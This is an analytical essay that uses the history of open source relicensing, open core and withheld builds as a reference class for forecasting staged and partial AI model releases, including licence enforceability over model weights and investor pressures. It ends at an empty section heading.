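# What software relicensing history predicts about staged and partial AI model release

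## Software licences, open core and the parts of an AI release

Open source software is software whose owner lets anyone use, change and redistribute it for any purpose. Companies write a good deal of it, and since 2018 a number of them have moved popular projects to more restrictive terms, a change called relicensing. In some cases other developers copied the last open version and continued it as a rival product, known as a hard fork or simply a fork. AI companies make a similar decision each time they finish a model. They can keep it on their own servers, publish some of it or publish all of it, and they can decide differently for the next one.

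The software cases began years before the AI ones, and the outcomes of many are public. A forecaster can therefore use them as a reference class, the set of past cases that gives a forecast its starting probability. The question is what they imply about which AI models developers will publish, which safety-relevant parts they will hold back, how long they will wait, and how users will respond.

Companies that build on somebody else's model have the most direct stake in how its successors are released. A firm that has spent a year adapting a downloadable model to insurance claims has a problem if the successor exists only as a paid online service. GitHub's policy team warned software developers of a similar risk in *What’s up with these new not-open source licenses?*, saying that a project that brings in most of one company's revenue is more exposed to relicensing than a project with a nonprofit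 home and several large contributors. Building on somebody else's model is still worthwhile. Foster (2025) argues in *Openness in AI and downstream governance* that even partly open models cut costs for firms further down the chain and help them build skills.

Safety researchers need the model itself for some experiments. If a model is available only through a website, nobody outside the developer can remove its refusals and measure its underlying capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stresses that nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for download. Policymakers therefore need rules about testing to take effect before release. No common standard exists for release decisions, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider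 too dangerous to release.

### Licences and what they permit

Copyright law gives a program's owner the exclusive right to copy and modify it. A licence gives others permission to do so, usually with conditions. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that approves open source licences, lists ten criteria in *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006). Most of the problems described below arise from the sixth, which says a licence may not restrict anyone from using the program in a specific field, including business.

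Permissive licences impose few conditions. Under the Apache License 2.0, a common one, a company may build the code into a closed product and sell it if it keeps the copyright notices, passes on the licence text and marks the files it changed. Copyleft licences add a condition on sharing. The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* defines copyleft as a way of making a program free and requiring all modified and extended versions to be free too. The Affero General Public License (AGPL) extends the condition to online use, so anyone who runs a modified version on a server must offer its source code to the people who use it there.

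Neither kind stops a large cloud company from renting out a smaller company's database as a service. Source-available licences are meant to prevent this. They let people read the code, and usually change it, but restrict some uses, most often selling the software as a competing service.

The Server Side Public License (SSPL), which the database company MongoDB introduced in 2018, lets anyone offer the software as a service if they publish the source code of everything they use to run that service. MongoDB's *Server Side Public License FAQ* lists management, monitoring, backup, storage and hosting software, enough for a user to run the same service alone. Few cloud providers could accept this condition, so critics said that the licence discriminates against one field of business. Horowitz (2018), in *Approval*, a message to the Open Source Initiative's review list, replied for MongoDB that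 the rules are the same for everyone and only their effects differ. The Open Source Initiative has not approved the licence. Horowitz's reading of the text is fair, but a forecaster should care more about the licence's effect, which comes close to a ban.

The Business Source License (BSL) lets anyone copy, change and redistribute code and use it for testing or development, but production use (running it for real work) needs a commercial licence unless the owner has added an exception. The code passes automatically to an open source licence on a date the owner sets, or after four years at the latest. MariaDB, which created the BSL, states in *Adopting and Developing BSL Software* that it is not an open source licence. The exceptions can be broad. HashiCorp's *Business Source License* (2023), which covers the company's tools for managing cloud servers, has a four-year delay and allows production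 use except in products that compete with HashiCorp's own.

The delay runs separately for each version. *Moving Away From Open Source* (Goodwin, 2024), a law firm's overview, gives the example of a version 1.0 released on 1 January 2024 with a three-year delay, which becomes open source on 1 January 2027. Version 1.1, released on 1 June 2024, becomes open source on 1 June 2027. A user who insists on open source terms can therefore use any version that is at least three years old. Of all the software arrangements, this one most resembles the staged release of an AI model, in which access widens over time, but under the BSL the owner commits to the date in advance.

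### Open core

Some companies keep their software's open source licence and sell something alongside the software. In an open core business, the basic product is open source and some features are proprietary.

Suppose a company called Larder makes a program that restaurants use to track their stock. Larder Core, released under the Apache License, counts ingredients, reads barcodes and warns when stock runs low. Larder Pro, which is closed source, adds support for several branches, staff permissions and automatic orders to suppliers. A single café can use Core for free indefinitely, while a chain of forty restaurants pays for Pro because it needs the extra features.

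Larder decides which features go in Core and which go in Pro, and it can put every new feature in Pro without changing Core's licence. The product as a whole then becomes more closed every year, and a forecaster who tracks only licence changes misses it. AI developers can do the same with a product line. OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025 but kept GPT-5 on its own servers. This is a partial release, in which the developer makes some parts of a model or product line public and withholds others.

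### Relicensing and contributor agreements

A licence binds only the people who receive the code, so the owner may publish the next version on any terms, or not publish one. The new terms don't apply to copies already in circulation. The *Apache License 2.0* (2004), as listed in SPDX's public catalogue of licences, grants every recipient a copyright licence that is "perpetual" and "irrevocable". When MongoDB changed its terms, every version of its free server from before 16 October 2018 stayed under the AGPL. Under the BSL, too, an owner can narrow the exceptions only for future versions. Other developers can therefore fork the last free version, and the owner cannot legally stop them.

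Outside contributions complicate a company's freedom to relicense its software. Someone who sends in a bug fix normally keeps the copyright in it, and without a separate agreement the fix comes under the project's existing licence. This hardly matters if that licence is permissive, since the company may use the fix in a closed product like anyone else. A copyleft licence can block the change, because the company must get each contributor's consent or remove their code.

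A contributor licence agreement (CLA) removes this obstacle in advance by giving the project's owner a broad, permanent licence to modify, sublicense and distribute the contribution, often including the right to put it under new terms. The contributor usually still owns the code and may use it elsewhere. *Contributor Agreements*, a chapter in the project management handbook *Producing Open Source Software*, recommends CLAs as a sensible legal precaution. It also describes a lighter alternative, the Developer Certificate of Origin, in which a contributor only confirms the right to submit the code under the project's existing licence, and the owner gains no special rights over it.

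A CLA is thus strong evidence that a company can relicense, but weak evidence that it intends to. The agreement's stated purpose deserves little trust. HashiCorp once described the purpose of its agreement as keeping its projects under free and open source licences, but had removed that phrase by the time of the 2023 change. Both versions gave the company the same right over outsiders' code, according to *HashiCorp's license change* (2023), a report from the Linux news site LWN.

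### The parts of an AI release

An AI release has more parts than a software release, and they come from different stages of development. In pretraining, a model learns patterns from a very large body of text or other data. This produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Further training teaches it to do both, and the part that teaches it to refuse or otherwise handle harmful requests is called safety tuning. The developer may also run safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs and outputs.

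Each part does something different for safety:

- Pretraining data and code let outsiders check what the model learned from, including whether the developer filtered out dangerous material.
- Base weights show what the model can do without safety tuning, which helps researchers who measure dangerous capabilities and also anyone who wants a model that never refuses.
- Tuned weights carry the refusals, and whoever holds them can test that behaviour or train it away.
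- Safety-tuning data show which requests the developer taught the model to refuse, so that others can find gaps or repeat the training on a derivative model (one that somebody has made by modifying published weights).
- Safety classifiers catch harmful prompts and answers that the model lets through, provided that whoever runs the model runs them as well.
- Evaluations, meaning the test questions, the code and the results, let outsiders check the developer's safety claims and repeat the tests on modified versions.
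- Documentation, such as a model card, warns users of known limits and risks.
- The licence can forbid harmful uses and gives the developer legal grounds for complaint.

The parts of an AI release differ greatly in how well they prevent misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from the training data can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences that developers add afterwards, though it may also remove useful abilities. The licence protects least. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but its models allegedly served Chinese military purposes anyway, and Özcan and colleagues conclude from this case that access to the weights matters more than the legal text. Closed developers rely on several layers of protection. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists these as training, content classifiers and enforcement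 of use policies. Someone who downloads the weights gets the effects of the training but can run the model without the classifiers.

A single AI model release often has several licences. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a checklist for grading releases, assigns approved open source licences to code, a permissive data licence to the weights, and a Creative Commons licence to documents. The Swiss model family in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) is published almost in full. Its weights and its training and evaluation code are under the Apache License, and all its training data are public, but users must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading the weights.

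Most developers publish much less, and their reasons vary with the part. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) separates material that helps outsiders analyse risk, such as data records and evaluation results, from material that helps them rebuild the model, such as training code and settings. Developers may withhold either to protect intellectual property. They may also withhold the risk material because of privacy and consent, and the rebuilding material because of competition and misuse. This matters for forecasting because a developer under commercial pressure has an obvious reason to hide its training code and a much weaker one to hide its test results.

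### From hosted access to fully open release

Releases fall along a range. The table compares the seven levels in Bengio and colleagues with the nearest levels in Solaiman's gradient. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's programs send requests to the model. The example in the last row comes from *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026).

| Level (Bengio and colleagues) | What outsiders can do | Example | Nearest level (Solaiman) |
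|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) | Fully closed |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 | Hosted access |
| API access to the model | Call the model from their own programs | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Cloud-based or API access |
| API access to fine-tuning | Train a custom version through the developer's service | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Cloud-based or API access |
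| Open-weight | Download, run and modify the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 | Downloadable |
| Weights, data and code with use restrictions | Also study and rerun the training, within the licence's limits | BLOOM (BigScience) | Fully open |
| Fully open | The same, for any purpose | OLMo (Ai2) | Fully open |

The two scales classify BLOOM differently. Solaiman counts it as fully open because the project published all its components, while Bengio and colleagues place it a level lower because its licence restricts some uses. The Open Source Initiative's sixth criterion rules out such restrictions, so "open source AI" is ambiguous when a model's components are all public but its licence limits their use. The Initiative's definition for AI adds to the confusion, since it requires weights, code and detailed information about the training data but not the data themselves. "Open-weight" is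 the safer term because it means only that people can download the weights, whatever the licence and whatever else the developer withholds.

Solaiman's gradient also has a level for gradual or staged release, between fully closed and hosted. Staging is easier to forecast as movement along the gradient than as a point on it. In the standard example, OpenAI released four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months in 2019, smallest first, and studied possible harms between releases. Gating, where a developer chooses who gets access, is a separate decision that can apply to both hosted and downloadable models. It is a weak control for downloadable models because one approved user can pass the files to anybody.

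A more open release does not guarantee that people can use the model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally takes at least eight high-end graphics processors, which cost at least $200,000 before servers. For a university safety group without that money, a closed model with a cheap API may be more accessible, at least for experiments that need only questions and answers.

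Making a model more open is easier than reversing that step. A developer can switch off a hosted model overnight or repair it for every user at once. Once a model has been released for download, sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but private copies survive and nobody can force their holders to install a fix. Like a software owner, the developer can still choose stricter terms for the next version.

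## Counting the software cases: who relicensed, why, and what it earned them

The table below lists the main relicensings since 2018. Most of the companies sell databases or other server software that Amazon, Microsoft and Google can host and rent out to their own cloud customers. Dawn Foster's *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024) and the analyst firm RedMonk document most of the dates and terms.

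| Company and product | Date | Old terms | New terms | Stated reason | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB (database) | October 2018 | AGPL | SSPL | Cloud providers sold the database as a service and the AGPL did not stop them | Versions from before the change |
| Confluent (data streaming) | December 2018 | Apache 2.0 | Confluent Community License, for some components | Cloud providers sold its software as a service | Apache Kafka, the core, which belongs to a foundation |
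| Elastic (search engine) | February 2021 | Apache 2.0 | SSPL or Elastic License | Amazon profited without collaborating | Versions up to 7.10 |
| HashiCorp (Terraform and other tools) | August 2023 | Mozilla Public License | BSL | Competitors used the code without matching HashiCorp's work on it | Earlier versions, and newer ones after four years |
| Redis (database) | March 2024 | BSD, a permissive licence | Redis Source Available License or SSPL | Cloud providers profited while Redis paid for development | Versions up to the 7.2 series |
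| Cockroach Labs (CockroachDB) | August 2024 | BSL | The company's own enterprise licence | Large companies used the free edition without paying | Versions old enough to have passed to the Apache License |
| Cal.com (scheduling) | April 2026 | AGPL | Proprietary, with the code hidden | AI tools can search public code for weaknesses | Cal.diy, a reduced edition |

CockroachDB changed its license for the second time in 2024. It had already left open source for the BSL in 2019, and *The Future of the Open Source Definition* (Riehle, 2023) listed its maker among the relicensers. A count of departures from open source should therefore exclude the 2024 change.

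Redis also relicensed in stages. According to the law firm Goodwin, it restricted its add-on modules in 2018 and again in November 2022, and kept the core database under the BSD licence until March 2024. In 2018 the company had promised that the core would always stay under that licence. It broke the promise in less than six years, and its earlier restrictions on the modules were a better predictor of the change than the promise was.

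Control over the code seems to matter more than any promise. Foster found that in the year before each licence change, Elastic's regular contributors wrote 96% of the lines added to Elasticsearch, and HashiCorp's wrote 93% of those added to Terraform. Redis is the exception. Outsiders made more than half of its commits (individual code changes), but Redis could still change the terms because the old licence was permissive.

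A project that nobody owns takes far longer to relicense. HashiCorp changed Terraform's licence in a day, but LLVM, a toolkit for building compilers that many companies develop together, has taken years to move to a new open licence. Hall (2026) reports in *Eight Years Later, LLVM Puts Relicensing to Bed* that new contributions have carried the Apache License since 2019, but that the work of moving the older code to it was still not quite finished in November 2026.

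### The CHAOSS list and its gaps

Foster counts about 18 projects that vendors moved out of open source between 2018 and late 2024. The count is based on a public data file at CHAOSS, a Linux Foundation project that measures the health of open source communities. It includes only projects that belong to vendors, meaning companies whose main business is selling software or services. Each project must have moved from a licence that the Open Source Initiative approves to one that it does not.

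The file began when someone on a chat channel for corporate open source staff asked whether a list of relicensed projects existed. According to *List of open source projects that have been relicensed*, a copy of the thread, others suggested HashiCorp and Akka and pointed to a Wikipedia page, and one participant turned the answers into a dataset. Another participant had come across relicensed projects that had nothing to do with databases, and wished that GitHub would record such changes automatically. Foster was still inviting additions in the July 2024 slides *License Changes, Forks, and Project Health*.

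A list built from memory will favour famous companies whose users complained loudly, and can easily miss smaller cases such as Chat2DB, a program for querying databases. Chat2DB became source-available with version 5.3.0. Companies may still use it internally for free, but may no longer host it for outsiders or build it into a product. Botmonster Tech's *Chat2DB stopped being open source at version 5.3.0* (2026) also reports that most software listings still describe it as open source.

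The definition deliberately excludes some cases. Grafana and MinIO, which RedMonk (2025) mentions, moved from the Apache License to the stricter AGPL, but neither company counts because both licences are open source. Individuals don't count either, which excludes the developer Daniel Saidi. In October 2026 he archived OnboardingKit, a free code library, and replaced it with a closed one that has a free tier and a paid plan. It is the first of several projects he intends to convert (Saidi, 2026, *Closing Up*).

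For a forecaster, the file's largest gap is that it contains only projects whose owners relicensed, so it can't show what share of all projects do. RedMonk's *The State of Open Source Licensing in 2026* (2026) looked at public code more broadly and found source-available licences too rare to measure in a statistically meaningful way, with no upward trend. The survey excludes projects with no licence, which are probably 80% or more of those on GitHub. Riehle, by contrast, calls the relicensing of a vendor's open source product "a foregone conclusion".

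These statements are compatible because they describe very different populations. Nearly all public code belongs to people who have nothing to sell. The useful denominator is the number of commercially valuable projects that are each controlled by one company. Neither CHAOSS nor RedMonk supplies that number, so it has to be guessed, and the guess greatly affects the result. Eighteen projects in six years is about three a year. If 200 companies each had one such project, the risk for each would be 1.5% a year, or about 7% over five years. If only 60 did, it would be 5% a year, or about 23% over five years. The count of eighteen is also slightly uncertain, since HashiCorp moved several projects with a single decision.

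### How access narrowed

The owners of the projects on the CHAOSS list put new terms on code that mostly stayed readable. Other owners left the licence alone and withheld something else. Foster and Germonprez (2026), in *Value Capture Dynamics in Open Source*, describe three of them:

- Linkerd, which manages traffic between the parts of a large application, belongs to a foundation, but all of its maintainers worked for one company, Buoyant. In February 2024 Buoyant stopped giving the public its stable release images, the packaged copies that are ready to run. The source code is still public, so a user without a contract has to build and test a copy from it or find another supplier.
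- Puppet, a tool for configuring large numbers of servers, now belongs to Perforce. In November 2024 Perforce announced that it would publish source code less often. The public version is still under the Apache License but runs several releases behind the commercial one, which is free only up to 25 machines.
- Bitnami supplied ready-made images of popular server programs for years. In August 2025 its owner, Broadcom, put new versions and security updates behind a subscription, and the source code stayed under the Apache License.

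Puppet's case went furthest, because development itself moved out of public view and other developers forked the project. With Linkerd and Bitnami, only the packaged product moved out of public view. The Linkerd case also weakens the common advice to prefer projects owned by a neutral foundation. Foundation ownership can stop a company from changing the licence, but it does little to stop the company from keeping its employees' finished work for paying customers.

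Cal.com instead closed its product and left the public a smaller edition. Saidi's library is a similar case, except that the public keeps the complete old version and gets no more updates.

The tally is about 18 projects with new terms, three with restricted development or releases, and one clear case of a reduced public edition. These counts are not a reliable guide to how common each method is, because licence changes are easier to find. Volunteers have collected them for years, and each one changes a file in the project on a known day. When a company stops publishing builds, the licence file stays the same. The other methods are probably more common than four cases suggest, and they are also the closest to partial release of an AI model.

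### Cal.com and the security argument

Cal.com, which makes software for booking meetings, closed its code on 14 April 2026 after five years as an open source company. Until then, customers could run all of the software on their own servers. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* (2026), chief executive Bailey Pumfleet gave security as the only reason. Pumfleet wrote that finding a weakness used to take a skilled person a great deal of time, whereas an AI model can search a public codebase systematically. Defenders couldn't rely on any one commercial AI scanner, because each found different flaws.

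Cal.diy, the edition that the company left to the public, covers one person's scheduling needs. It lacks team accounts, automated workflows, booking forms that route visitors, usage statistics and the login controls that large customers want, according to Rudra (2026) in *Cal.com Goes Close Source Because "AI Can Easily Exploit Open Source Software"*. Its documentation recommends it only for personal use. However, its MIT licence imposes fewer conditions than the AGPL did, so somebody who tracked only the licence on the public code would have recorded Cal.com as becoming more open.

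The main reply came from Discourse (2026), a company that has developed its forum software in public for 13 years. Discourse accepts that AI has made flaws faster to find, but argues that hiding the code removes more defenders than attackers. Outside researchers lose access, while attackers can still probe the running service and read the code the website sends to browsers. Discourse had just fixed 50 security issues in one monthly release after scanning its own code with an OpenAI model. It said a full scan costs about $2,000 at list price, or about $50 on a subscription.

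FOSS Force's *AI Pushes Cal.com to Shutter Open and Go Nonfree* called the move security through obscurity, arguing that AI can now reconstruct a program's logic from its compiled form. This objection is weaker than it looks because Cal.com runs its service on its own machines and has little reason to hand out the compiled server program, as a commenter on Slashdot's *Cal.com Is Going Closed Source Because of AI* noted. Discourse's point about cheap scanning is harder to answer, but defenders still have to fix all the flaws before an attacker exploits one. Discourse itself had paused its cash rewards for bug reports because AI had made discoveries so plentiful.

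Discourse did not accuse Cal.com of bad faith but thought security was "a convenient frame" for ordinary business pressures, such as competitors who copy the code, communities that are tiring to manage, and investors who wonder why the company gives its product away. Discourse was guessing from general experience and offered no inside evidence. Rudra made the more specific point that Cal.com had already rewritten its login and data-handling systems, so the public code and the running service were quite different before the announcement. Pumfleet's own post confirms this. Attackers who read the public code were therefore already learning less about the real service, and the company had evidently been developing a private product for some time.

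Cal.com's answer to such doubts comes from Pumfleet, who told ZDNet, in remarks that Slashdot reproduced, that the decision was "entirely" about the vulnerability that open source introduces and that the company would open the code again if the situation changed. Outsiders can't check the motive, but they can see whether the company reopens the code. If routine AI scanning makes public code safer over the next few years and Cal.com stays closed, Discourse's explanation will look more plausible.

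The answer matters less for a forecast than it might seem, because a company with commercial reasons to close now also has a respectable public reason, which makes closing easier whichever reason is sincere.

### Stated reasons and suspected ones

Before 2026 nearly every company in the table blamed competitors, usually cloud providers. According to a reader's comment on LWN (2025), MongoDB argued that the AGPL had failed to restrain cloud providers. The complaint has substance, because cloud providers can often run a service better than the startup that wrote the software, as the open source lawyer Richard Fontana said in a talk reported in *The exploitation paradox in open source* (Brockmeier, 2026). Fontana still disliked source-available licences, which he said are aimed at competitors but not openly presented that way.

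Other outsiders reject the complaint itself. Locati (2024), who criticised the changes at CockroachDB, Redis and the database company ScyllaDB, called the argument pointless because the licences allowed what the cloud providers were doing. In Locati's view, these companies won users by promising openness, and those users had trained on the software and would find it hard to switch later. After studying the Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis cases for three years, Foster and Germonprez concluded in their journal article *Freeriding and Rebellion* (2026) that accusations of freeriding became the justification for one-sided rule changes.

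Foster's explanation starts with investors. When a company earns most of its money from one open source project, its shareholders are disappointed to see larger firms profiting from the same code, and they press for terms that keep those firms out. In its financial study, RedMonk also attributes the trend largely to investor pressure. The dates roughly fit for three companies. MongoDB changed its licence one year after its shares began trading, HashiCorp after 20 months and Elastic after a little more than two years. Confluent doesn't fit, because it changed its licence two and a half years before it went public. Four companies are too few to establish much either way, and all of them have stock market listings because RedMonk selected for that.

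Riehle's theory is that a young product needs the goodwill of open source because free copies bring in users, some of whom later pay. GitHub's policy team describes the same mechanism, in which developers who use the free version work for companies that later become paying customers. Riehle argues that once a product has found its market and a reliable way of reaching buyers, the goodwill is worth less and the venture capitalists' need for a return takes priority. He concludes that vendor-owned software gets steadily less open, and that users should have expected it.

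This fits the table well, but the argument doesn't predict when a company will relicense. If a company hasn't relicensed yet, as with Discourse, which has kept its licence for 13 years, Riehle can always answer that its product isn't mature enough. The theory also predicts movement only away from open source, but Elastic and Redis later added an open source licence again. It works better as a claim that a company with an established product and impatient investors is more likely to relicense than a newcomer that still needs users.

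Antfly, a young database company, behaved as that version predicts. It started under the source-available Elastic License and moved everything to the Apache License in October 2026. In *How Antfly learned to stop worrying and love Apache 2.0*, its chief executive explained that users kept asking for open source (McDermott, 2026). McDermott also gave a newer reason, which is that a restrictive licence protects a company only if rivals would need years to write their own version, and with AI coding agents they no longer do.

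Three explanations from 2026 involve AI, but they led to different decisions. Pumfleet closed code because AI can attack it. Saidi closed code partly because AI companies train on it, and partly because fewer people were sending bug reports and improvements. McDermott opened code because AI can replace it. Cloud providers were not the immediate problem for any of the three, although McDermott had feared them at the start. A forecast that assumes the motives of 2018 to 2024 will continue unchanged is probably already out of date.

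### What relicensing earned

If relicensing reliably raised revenue, more companies would do it, and AI developers who withhold a model could expect a similar reward. In August 2024, Stephens of RedMonk looked for this effect in *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes*, which covers MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent, the companies that had changed a licence and published accounts as listed firms. Stephens plotted each company's revenue, market value and net income over time and marked the date of the licence change.

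Revenue rose at all four companies after the license change. At MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp, it grew at about the same rate as before. Confluent's growth can't be compared because its public accounts begin after the change. None of the four was making a profit when Stephens wrote. MongoDB's market value grew enormously, Elastic's grew moderately and HashiCorp's fell, and Stephens found no clear link between leaving open source and a company's value.

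Stephens acknowledges the study's weaknesses. A company's results reflect all of its decisions and the state of the economy, the time windows differ, and nobody can observe the same company without the licence change. Stephens also discloses that three of the four companies were RedMonk clients. HashiCorp is an especially poor test because it had only a year of results under the new licence, and by then its share price partly reflected IBM's offer to buy it.

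Steady growth is also hard to interpret. These companies said that cloud competition threatened their income. One of them might have been growing at 30% a year and been about to slow to 20% as Amazon took its customers. If the new licence kept growth at 30%, the change worked, even though the growth rate stayed the same. The study does rule out a large and obvious jump in revenue for these few companies.

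A plausible reason for the absence of a jump is that a licence barring competing services changes nothing for ordinary customers, who can still use the software for free. Withholding finished releases affects them directly. In October 2024, eight months after it restricted Linkerd's stable releases, Buoyant announced that its recurring revenue had doubled and that it had become profitable, and it spent part of the money on more maintainers. This is the company's own figure, without a comparison group, and companies whose restrictions failed rarely announce it. Still, it suggests that withholding the parts customers need every day may earn more than changing the legal terms.

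Later research has not filled the gap. *Open Source at a Crossroads* (2025), a research agenda on licensing, still lists the effect of licences on commercial success and market adoption among its open questions. Foster and Germonprez (September 2026) tell vendors that relicensing might bring financial benefits but also drive away users and contributors, and leave each vendor to weigh the two. Forecasters should be careful about treating the weak returns as a reason to expect less closure, because companies act on the revenue they hope for, and most of those in the table acted before anyone had measured the result.

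## Testing whether the software record applies to AI models

AI companies have compared open-weight models to open source software. In July 2026 more than 200 companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter against early restrictions on open models in the United States. It begins with the open source pioneers of the 1980s and presents open-weight AI as a similar choice. Elastic and Redis signed, although each had once stopped licensing its main product as open source.

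Other writers think the comparison is too favorable to AI. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, objects that open-weight models benefit from open source's good reputation but offer few of its advantages. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, also disputes the claimed benefits of open generative AI and wants it held to the same legal and ethical standards as closed systems.

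The objection rests on a real difference between source code and model weights. Source code is text that people wrote, so a reader can find the line that causes a fault and change it. Weights are numbers produced by a training run. Someone who has them can run the model and train it further, but usually cannot see why it behaves as it does, and cannot rebuild it without the training data and a great deal of hardware. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of a model that overuses the word "delve". The habit may come from formal Nigerian English in the training data, but outsiders can only guess.

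*Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*, from AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, offers a better match between software and AI models. Lambert compares a fully open model, with its data and training code, to an open source operating system, and an open-weight model to one installed version of a program. By this analogy, publishing weights is a bit like giving away a finished program that people may alter, while keeping what is needed to make the next one.

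A forecast can survive this difference. It needs the pressures on the owners to be alike, and those can be checked separately.

### Rival hosts

Amazon's sale of other companies' databases has a close counterpart in AI, where anyone with enough hardware can download a model and sell access to it, and the developer may earn nothing. Willison (2026), a programmer who collects odd model licences, documents the two-step response of Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. The 2025 licence for Kimi K2 asked only very large businesses to display the model's name. The 2026 licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell hosted models to sign a separate agreement if they and their affiliates take in more than $20 million a year. The technology blog Interconnected calls that threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

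So far this resembles MongoDB's 2018 relicensing, except that the hosts didn't leave. Seven were offering K3 when the weights came out, most at Moonshot's own price. Willison doesn't explain the matching prices. Per-use payments to Moonshot would explain them, and Interconnects reports that developers of open models are experimenting with licences that require such payments.

A developer may also want rival hosts. American export controls leave Chinese laboratories short of advanced chips, and an interviewee in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* says that publishing weights lets a model use other companies' computers. Elastic could have served many of the customers that Amazon took, but a laboratory without enough chips cannot serve all of its potential customers anyway, so it loses less to a host and gains a distributor. The pressure therefore carries over,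 but it should lead developers to charge hosts more often than ban them outright, at least while chips are scarce.

### Investors and other paymasters

In *Stop maligning commercial open source, start helping it*, Riehle reminds critics of Redis, MongoDB and HashiCorp that these companies turned large amounts of venture capital into open source software. The investors eventually wanted a return. Venture capital also funds many AI laboratories, in much larger sums.

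Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used data on AI models from Hugging Face to fit an economic model in which developers choose how open to be and other firms then choose which AI model to build on. They estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its short-term costs, so developers must be counting on later gains. The exact figure depends on the assumptions of their economic model, but the overall finding fits Riehle's theory of software. It also means that a laboratory may close its models early if its investors stop believing in those later gains.

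The comparison is weaker for developers with other income. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model" and groups their backers by purpose. Nvidia wants to sell chips, IBM sells consulting, and Google and Meta can pay for models out of advertising. China supports its laboratories through programs such as an $8 billion national fund. Interconnects cites reports that Nvidia is spending $26 billion on open models, hoping that thousands of companies will train their own models and buy the hardware to do it. A strong free model from Meta would cut into the income of OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to theirs.

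Shareholders in such companies may prefer openness, whereas almost none of the relicensing companies' shareholders had reason to. Christopher Foster, of the University of Manchester, calls this "strategic market openness" and expects it to last and perhaps grow. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is more doubtful that open weights can pay for themselves in the long run. The Chinese case is the hardest to judge because outsiders can't tell how much of the laboratories' openness is their own choice and how much is industrial policy, as Artzi (2026) acknowledges in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*.

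A forecaster should therefore ask who funds an AI model before asking how mature it is. A startup that depends on venture capital belongs in the software reference class. Nvidia doesn't, although it could stop releasing open models if they failed to bring in chip orders.

### Who owns the weights

An AI developer may not own anything that copyright protects, which may limit its freedom to change its terms. It otherwise seems able to change them without any contributor agreement, since its own staff usually make the weights and nobody outside sends patches.

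Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, give two reasons why American copyright law may not protect model weights. The first is that copyright needs a human author. The US Copyright Office compares a person who prompts an AI to someone who instructs a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning covers training, because the developer chooses the data and the method but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. The second is that copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are close to being a procedure.

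Compiled software, like model weights, is a file of numbers that no human can read, yet courts protect it by copyright. The argument against protecting weights in the same way is that compiled code translates a text that a programmer wrote, and weights do not. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also treats protection as unlikely, and warns that there is no settled precedent.

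Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* finds similar obstacles to copyright in Europe, but argues that the EU's separate database right could cover weights. That right lasts 15 years and belongs only to makers based in the EU. It covers investment in collecting existing material but not in creating new material, so the argument depends on treating training as organising existing data. If a court accepted the argument, the French developer Mistral could use the right to enforce its terms, while Meta and Moonshot could not.

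Other people may also have claims on the weights. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), researchers can sometimes extract memorised text from a model, which is evidence that the weights encode it. The Copyright Office considers anything contained in weights a fixed copy, though no court decision supports this view. A developer could have no rights in its own model and still have obligations to the people who wrote its training data.

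Copyright lets a developer enforce licence terms against anyone who copies a model, because copying without permission is unlawful, whereas a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose a company downloads a model under terms that forbid competing services, then posts a copy elsewhere. If copyright doesn't protect the model, a second company that takes the copy is not bound by those terms. It also doesn't need the developer's permission, so the developer cannot stop it by withdrawing permission.

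Federal law may also override a contract that recreates copyright. Henderson and Lemley think that clauses against competitors are the most likely to be overridden, and that bans on harmful uses are more likely to survive. This is a problem for a developer that wants to copy HashiCorp, whose licence depends on a clause against competitors. Most courts are more willing to enforce a promise to pay, which may be another reason to charge hosts instead of excluding them. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no model developer had sued for damages or an injunction over its terms. They suspect that companies that train on text scraped from other people's websites don't want courts to enforce terms of use more strictly.

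New licence texts help only a little, because a licence cannot grant permission over a right that the law doesn't recognise. The Linux Foundation released OpenMDW 1.1, a licence framework for models, in May 2026. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* attributes the need for it to the poor fit between software licences and AI.

In practice, licence terms probably still work on large, visible companies, which have legal departments and want good relations with the developer, but they work badly on everyone else. HashiCorp could publish its code and use the licence to keep competitors away. An AI developer can get the same result more safely by withholding the model's weights. Licence changes will therefore understate how much AI developers are restricting access, even more than they did in software.

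### Outside contributors

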